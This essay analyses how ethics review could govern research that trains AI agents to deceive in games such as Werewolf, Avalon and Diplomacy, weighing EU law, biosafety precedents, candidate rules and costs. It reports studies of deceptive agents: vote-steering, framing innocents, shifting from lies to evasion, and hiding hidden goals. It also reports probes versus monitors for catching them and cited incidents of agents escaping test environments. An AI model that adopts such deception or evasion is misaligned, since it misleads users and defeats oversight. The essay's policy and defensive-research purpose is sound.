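Besides setting rules for large models, the Act bans some uses of AI. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited selling, supplying or using a system that employs purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A false alibi in a game of Werewolf might change a player's vote, but losing a game is not significant harm.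 A fake investment adviser built from the same model could meet every condition, and its operator could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when somebody supplies or uses such a system, and does not require anyone to ask permission before training one.

The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI could affect commercial games more directly. It is unclear whether a studio that sells an online Werewolf game with AI players could fulfill this duty with a notice that "some players may be programs" or would have to mark each program's seat. Marking the seats would prevent programs from pretending to be human, even if the players had agreed to it.

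Two exclusions in Article 2 put most academic projects outside the Act. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university that trains a Werewolf agent against software is therefore outside the Act. So is a company developing the same agent for a product, as long as it tests the agent in its own laboratory. If the company enters the agent in a public league, the second exclusion no longer applies, and the company would have to show that the agent is solely for scientific research. Meta could have argued this for Cicero, but a games studio preparing a product could not.

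The Act also has a consent procedure for real-world tests, but it covers only high-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and policing, so it would not apply to a test like the one Cicero's opponents took part in. Under the procedure, a developer must submit a plan to a national authority for approval and obtain each participant's informed consent. Participants may withdraw at any time and ask for the deletion of their personal data. The list includes systems meant to influence how people vote in elections, but not systems meant to influence votes in a game such as Avalon. The Act therefore has stricter consent rules for a trial of software that sorts job applications than for a trial of a game-playing agent that lies to people for several hours. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone most of the Act's other duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

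Researchers largely have to work out for themselves whether any of this applies. ICML tells authors that they are responsible for complying with the Act where it applies, and mentions the list of banned practices. A conference reviewer in another country is unlikely to know whether a league in Hungary counted as a real-world test.

### Dual-use review in the life sciences

In biology, the US government has gone further and named experiments that need special review because others could misuse the results. Hurley, in the second part of her essay for PRIM&R, called this a notable exception to the usual tolerance of downstream risk. Under policies from 2012 and 2014, a project needed review if it involved one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and researchers expected it to produce one of seven listed effects. These included making the agent spread more easily,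 helping it resist treatment or evade detection, and changing which species it can infect.

A scientist could check a project against both lists in a few minutes. If it matched, a committee at the institution judged whether the results could easily be misused to cause serious harm. If so, the committee and the funding agency worked out a plan to reduce the risk, which might change the experiment, add security or limit what the team published. The agency could also refuse to fund the project. Unlike a conference, the committee and the agency could intervene before the dangerous organism existed.

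The lists were precise, but they could miss dangerous work. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed even many vaccinated mice. People immediately wondered whether the same change would work in smallpox. Mousepox, which does not infect humans, was not among the 15 agents, so the later policy would not have required review of the experiment.

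US policy has since moved away from a short list of agents. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (December 2025) explains the change. An executive order of 5 May 2025 directed the government to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" until it issued a new policy. Officials had 120 days to revise or replace the old one, and they missed the deadline. The order covers any pathogen or toxin and keeps the seven effects, but adds the condition that the research "could cause significant societal consequences". The National Institutes of Health told the scientists it funds to identify and report such work themselves. According to the article, biosafety committees know how to recognise the seven effects, but no earlier policy for institutions had called for them to judge consequences for society.

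Biology researchers and their institutions are thus now expected to make the kind of prediction that the long-range effects clause excludes from ethics boards' review. The older system was easier to use because it was based on what was in the laboratory and what the experiment would do to it.

A list of agents would be almost useless for deception training. Dangerous pathogens are few and laboratories keep them locked up, whereas there are many capable language models, anyone can download them, and developers release new ones all the time. A list naming specific models such as Qwen3-4B would be out of date within months, and a list naming every open model would cover most of the field.

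A list of effects would work better, because in reinforcement learning the researchers write down what they reward. It might include rewarding an agent when another player comes to believe something false, or training it to get past a lie detector, which is the closest equivalent of helping a germ evade detection. A reviewer could check for either by reading a few lines of code. The first item would clearly cover Zhang and colleagues' Minion but not their villagers, because the Minion was rewarded for votes against a player who was not the werewolf.

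But what researchers reward is only a rough guide to what an agent learns. Such a list of rewards would not cover Cicero, even though Cicero filtered out messages that might warn a victim. It would also miss the models that El and Zou trained to win over customers, which became more deceptive. Extending the list to any reward for influencing people would cover them, but it would also cover the ordinary training of chatbots on users' ratings.

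The comparison with biology also fails because a virus that spreads more easily between people is dangerous wherever it escapes, while an agent that has learned to win as a werewolf may be harmless outside the game. Experiments on transfer so far give only weak reasons to think otherwise. Researchers could describe deception training almost as exactly as the old policies described work on anthrax, but they could not yet say as confidently which of the listed projects are dangerous.

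## Four possible rules for deciding which projects must ask first

Under the old American policy, a biologist could look up whether an experiment needed special review. Nobody has drawn up such a list for deception-heavy games, so anyone who wants prior review has to say which projects must ask and at what stage. Four rules cover the main choices:

- Present law, with nothing added. Ethics boards see only the projects that funders and universities already require researchers to submit.
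- An all-developers rule. Present law would apply to anyone who tests an agent on people, including private companies.
- A tiered rule. A project would need review if participants are unaware, the model is very capable, the team will release it, or a test has shown that its deception carries over outside the game.
- A deception-training rule. A board would have to approve any training that rewards deception before it starts.

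All four sound reasonable in the abstract, so it helps to try them on particular projects. Suppose that four American teams are about to begin:

- A university team will train a small open model to play Werewolf against other software, then post the model online.
- A large AI company will add Werewolf, poker and similar games to the many tasks on which it trains its next frontier model, one of the most capable in the world.
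- A games company will enter an off-the-shelf language model in an online Diplomacy league for two months without telling the players.
- A university team will pay adults to haggle for an hour with an agent it has trained to bargain. They know that it is a program, that it may bluff, and what the study is for.

### Four projects under each rule

Under current law, only the negotiation study has to go to an ethics board, and the university would probably find it exempt. The University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025) reports that the typical wait at its health and behavioural sciences board is 10.5 days for an exempt study and 55 days for one needing full-board review. The other three teams could start immediately. No ethics board would see the AI company's plan, though the company has its own safety tests and some duties under European law.

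The all-developers rule would stop the games company, at least until it persuaded a board that the bot must stay secret. The rule would not cover the small Werewolf model, which plays only against software, or the training of the frontier model. If the AI company later paid volunteers to argue with the finished model, a board would review that test.

This rule would keep the old definition of research, so a games company that publishes nothing might still fall outside it. Phoebe Friesen of McGill University and her colleagues, writing about health research with AI, recommended that risk and uncertainty trigger review instead, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. Regulators would have to make that change, since individual boards cannot.

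The tiered rule could work through a short form with four questions:

- Will anyone deal with the agent without knowing that it is a program or that a study is going on? If so, an ethics board reviews the plan before anyone plays.
- Is the model more capable than a set threshold? If so, a panel with technical expertise reviews the plan before training starts.
- Will people outside the team be able to use or download the model? If so, the team tests whether its deception carries over outside the game, and one reviewer reads the results before release.
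- Has a test shown that the deception does carry over? If so, the panel decides whether and how the team may release the model.

The league bot would go to an ethics board and the frontier model to the panel. The Werewolf team could start training immediately but would face a short check before posting its model. The negotiation team would answer no to every question and wait only for its exemption. The transfer test must be compulsory before release, or a team could avoid review by never measuring transfer.

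The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) supports the general idea by recommending that the strictness of research rules match the risk. It cites ethics boards' system of exempt, expedited and full review as a model. It also calls for repeat checks in case new information changes the risk, which would matter here because a single good experiment could change what researchers believe about transfer.

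The deception-training rule would require the Werewolf team to go to a board before it trained anything. It would probably cover the AI company too, though someone would first have to find the games among the company's other training tasks. It would not cover the league bot, because the games company trains nothing and only tells an existing model to play. A project with no human players might therefore wait two months, while the only project that misleads people about what they are dealing with would go ahead without review.

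| Rule | Catches | Misses | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Negotiation study | League bot, frontier model, small Werewolf model | Negotiation study, by about 10 days |
| All-developers rule | League bot, negotiation study | Small Werewolf model, training of the frontier model | League bot, by perhaps two months; negotiation study as now |
| Tiered rule | League bot, frontier model, small Werewolf model at release | Small models that a team trains and uses in private | League bot and frontier model; release of the Werewolf model, by days; negotiation study as now |
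| Deception-training rule | Small Werewolf model, probably the frontier model | League bot | Both of those, and perhaps the negotiation study and poker research |

### Harm that nobody can undo

People can refuse a study, leave it or stay on their guard only if they know about it. The Diplomacy players won't know, so somebody else has to look after their interests before the league starts. Even if the harm is small and the company explains everything afterwards, the players will have lost the choice to refuse. This argument applies only to the league bot, since nobody in the other three projects is studied without knowing it at the time.

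The argument about release applies to the Werewolf model. A team can delete a bad training run, but it can't take back a model that other people have copied. People often reply that one more small model adds little danger. That is convincing when similar models already exist, but less so when the model is the first of its kind. A short check would be enough to find out which is the case.

A reviewer also knows much more just before release than before training. For example, the agent that He and colleagues trained framed known innocents in 34% of its hidden-side speeches at its best checkpoint and 40% after the longest training, which nobody could have learned from a project plan. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), based on workshops and interviews with ethics committee members and researchers, recommends reviewing high-risk AI research in stages,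 with a separate check at publication.

For a frontier model, a check before release may come too late. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. Some of these incidents happened during training or testing. A small Werewolf model that can only send messages to other players has no such opportunities. This difference is the reason for reviewing very capable models before training and small ones afterwards.

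### Bluffing in a three-card game

To apply the deception-training rule, boards would need to know which training rewards deception, and almost any game with hidden information rewards it. Kuhn Poker is about as simple as such games get. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Either may bet one more chip, and the other must then match it or fold.

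Suppose the first player declines to bet. The second player should always bet with the king and, in the best strategy, should also bet one time in three with the jack, although the jack can never win if the players compare cards. A first player who holds the queen and sees a bet is then facing a king three times in four and a jack one time in four. Matching the bet costs one chip and wins three if the bet was a bluff, so the average gain is

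(1/4 × 3) − (3/4 × 1) = 0

The player with the queen does equally well by matching or folding. If the second player never bluffed, the first could safely fold every queen, and the second would win less with the king.

A project called SPIRAL used simple two-player games, including Kuhn Poker, to make language models better at reasoning. A program that learns Kuhn Poker well learns to bluff, whatever its developers intended. A broad reading of the deception-training rule would require the SPIRAL team to get permission, as well as a team whose negotiating agent gets better prices if it hides how much it is willing to pay. A narrow reading, limited to rewards for making someone believe something false, would miss most agents that learn to deceive because it helps them win.

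Supporters could limit the rule to agents that mislead in words. That would exempt Kuhn Poker, where the players only bet, but the negotiation agent would still need approval. The tiered rule has the same problem, because somebody has to decide which teams fill in the form. The problem is milder, though, because a team that fills in the form unnecessarily loses only a few minutes, and it is much easier to tell whether people know about the agent than whether a reward encourages deception.

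### Would the work move elsewhere?

A strict rule in one country might move this research elsewhere without reducing it, and much of the work is already spread across several countries. Zhang and colleagues trained their vote-steering agents mainly at Peking University and the Chinese company Alibaba, with two co-authors in Chicago. A second team, He and colleagues, did similar work at Carnegie Mellon University with Fujitsu, starting from one of Alibaba's open models. The second team's main run needed about 52,000 games, all between models that anyone can download. An American rule on training would have applied to the Carnegie Mellon team but not to most of Zhang's team, and both teams published their methods.

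A strict rule for universities might also push researchers into companies, where they might still build the same agents and outsiders would know less about them. According to Relias Media, Friesen described many of the technology industry's ethics boards as advisory, internal and hidden from the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that companies often keep their committees' decisions secret and bind outside experts with confidentiality agreements.

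The objection is much weaker when a project involves human participants. A developer can rent computers in another country, but it still needs American participants to study American Diplomacy players, and lawmakers can write a rule that applies wherever the participants are. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI research would move to avoid ethics review, so the size of the effect is a guess. The risk of research moving is still a good reason to start with rules about participants, which are the hardest to avoid by moving.

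### Games that help catch liars

Researchers also use deception-heavy games to build defences. *WOLF* (2025) measures lying and lie detection for each statement in a game of Werewolf, whereas earlier tests mostly recorded only who won or was voted out. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation* (2026) builds on this by measuring how an accusation changes other players' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused.

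Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained lie detectors on 250 simplified games of Avalon, in which two of the five players were secretly evil. Language models wrote nearly all the conversation. The researchers gave each speaker a skill level and one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, half-truths or gaslighting. They trained a small open model on these conversations, together with written reasoning about whom to suspect and what the suspects wanted others to believe. On 25 new games, their best detector beat three leading models and matched a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games that people had played, every detector they trained did better than the untrained model. This test was small, but it suggests that training on mostly generated conversations can help models detect lies told by people.

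Hollinsworth and colleagues found benefits well outside games. They collected 163,016 conversations, some from deception games between language models, and used them to train "probes", which check a model's internal activity for signs that it is saying something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly working on a task the user had not requested. When comparing a guilty step with an innocent one, the best probe scored the guilty step higher 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. Games were only part of a group of sources that supplied 18% of the conversations, so most of the benefit may come from other data.

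Critics of review can fairly say that delaying such work has a downside, but most of it would not need permission even under the deception-training rule, because the researchers did not reward any model for lying. Saad and colleagues told existing models which tactics to use. Zhang and colleagues trained models to work out who was evil in Avalon, but they rewarded correct answers, and one model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%.

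Some defensive research needs models trained to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on models deliberately given hidden goals. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the probe could usually identify which one was lying. A deception-training rule would need a quick route for experiments like this, or it would slow research on detecting deception.

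Defensive projects can also create risks. Saad and colleagues posted their data online, including 4,000 lines of dialogue labelled by tactic, which somebody could use to train a model to lie better. A release check should therefore cover data as well as models. It should also cover what a detector misses. The probes target only false statements, while the agents that He and colleagues trained shifted from falsehoods towards evasion.

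### What boards cost and what they achieve

Even deciding that a project needs no review takes time. At the University of Michigan, researchers who asked the behavioural board typically waited eight days for that answer in the 2025 financial year. Expedited review, in which one or a few members read the plan, took 33 days, up from 18 the year before. These figures include the time researchers spent correcting their applications.

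Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports that 75% of expedited reviews finished within 11 days in the third quarter. The two universities may measure review time from different start and end points, but the gap suggests that a similar study could wait several times longer at one than at the other.

Boards also disagree about substance. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* attributes this partly to American rules that leave much to members' judgement, such as whether a study exposes people to risk "unnecessarily". The clearest evidence comes from medical trials at several hospitals, where many boards read the same plan. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* reports a wide range of opinions among boards and processing times of more than 90 days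 at a quarter of the centres. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months. The revised Common Rule now requires a single board for most multisite American studies, and a league with players in 50 states should also need only one.

Delay can ruin a study if events move faster than the review. *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials* describes a drug trial that went to 41 ethics committees and 14 drug regulators. The team had applied in seven countries by early May 2020, but only two approved the trial in time for it to recruit during the first waves of infection. The trial then stopped in Britain for a month because of a paper based on false data. A Werewolf study does not depend on the timing of an epidemic, and a team can keep training against software while a board reviews its plan for human players.

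Any benefits of this waiting are much harder to measure. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, a statement by a group that studies ethics review, notes that researchers have documented the burdens well but have hardly studied the benefits, partly because harms that did not happen are hard to count. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the responsible agencies had never assessed how well boards protect people. HHS later collected expert advice on how to measure this but adopted no new measure. OHRP aimed to carry out three or four routine inspections a year, so it would need at least 450 years to visit all of the roughly 1,800 organisations that ran boards.

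The 2018 changes to the Common Rule offer a rough natural experiment. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, examined audits at more than 100 research centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Between 2016 and 2024, the share of studies that were exempt rose from 6.1% to 21.9%, and the share of audited studies that needed continuing review fell from 83% to 47%. Over the whole period, auditors found 177 serious, unexpected harms caused by research in about 31,000 audits, with no significant trend.

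Tsan nevertheless concluded that the changes had weakened protection, because missing consent forms rose from 3 to 12 in every 10,000. The data do not establish this, since the study had no comparison group, missing forms peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, and the forms were missing from studies that still required consent. Lighter review did not visibly increase serious harm, but with only 13 to 39 cases a year, a moderate increase could easily have gone unnoticed. Most of these were medical studies, so serious harm should be far rarer in a Werewolf study.

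Opinion surveys add a little evidence. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 45% of researchers gave their committees the top rating of very effective, as did only 51% of committee members, even though the members were rating their own work.

### Boards that understand AI

An ordinary board may not know what to ask a team that trains agents. At a conference covered by the Report on Research Compliance (2024), Donella Comeau, vice chair of the ethics board at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said that most AI research gets standard treatment. Comeau also said that boards often receive incomplete information, partly because developers want to protect trade secrets, and called for standard forms for AI projects and for boards with authority to change a plan. In Relias Media's article, Brian Jackson of the University of Utah suggested the easier step of inviting computer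 scientists from the same campus to help.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants funders to pay committee members for their time, since many now serve as unpaid volunteers. It also wants committees to include people whom the research might affect, and researchers to write a statement of their work's wider social effects. A committee reviewing a Werewolf project could include one member who can read a reward function and another who has worked with fraud victims. American boards would still face the limit on weighing long-range effects, so the tiered rule has a separate panel weigh them.

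Universities could try the tiered rule before anyone makes it law. The National Academies point to the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of agencies and universities that tests new procedures on a small scale, but warn that smaller institutions may lack the resources to take part. A pilot could produce some of the missing evidence if universities recorded what reviewers changed and how long the reviews took.

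### When review pays

A review is worth its cost when

p × c × H > K

Here p is the probability that the project would cause a harm that review could prevent, c is the chance that the review catches it, H is the size of the harm in dollars, and K is the cost of the review and the delay. The numbers below are only illustrations. In them, a full review costs $4,000, which is 40 hours of work at $50 an hour plus $2,000 for a delay of about two months, during which the team can do other things.

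| | Undisclosed bot in a league | Small Werewolf model posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of preventable harm (p) | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that review catches it (c) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Size of the harm (H) | $8,000 | $10 million |
| Expected benefit of review (p × c × H) | $5,040 | $100 |
| Cost of full review (K) | $4,000 | $4,000 |

For the league, the harm is $100 for each of 80 players, slightly less than a player would earn for five hours at the rate Wongkamjan and colleagues paid. Review is worth its cost, but only narrowly, since it breaks even at about $79 a player. Because the company plans to hide the bot, harm is likely and a board would easily spot it, so the result depends mainly on how much not being misled is worth. Someone who puts the loss at $20 would skip review, while someone who thinks players have a right to know what they are dealing with would refuse to put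 a price on it. The company could avoid most of the problem by announcing the bot.

For the Werewolf model, the harm is fraud that criminals could not have committed with models they already had. Review has a low chance of preventing it because reviewers are poor at predicting misuse and someone else may release a similar model. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, full review costs 40 times what it is worth. A short check before release, using an automated test of how the model behaves in conversations outside the game, might take six hours and cost $300. On the generous assumption that it prevented as much fraud as full review, the short check would be worth its cost once the chance passed 3 in 10,000. Full review would be worth its cost only above 1 in 250.

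The three factors multiply, so a tenfold error in the size of the harm matters as much as one in its probability. But the probability is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether deception learned in Werewolf works on people outside the game. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the team should just post the model. At 1 in 1,000 it should go through the short check, and at 1 in 100 it should face a full review. An experiment on transfer could show which figure is closest, and one good experiment could inform the decision for every similar model.
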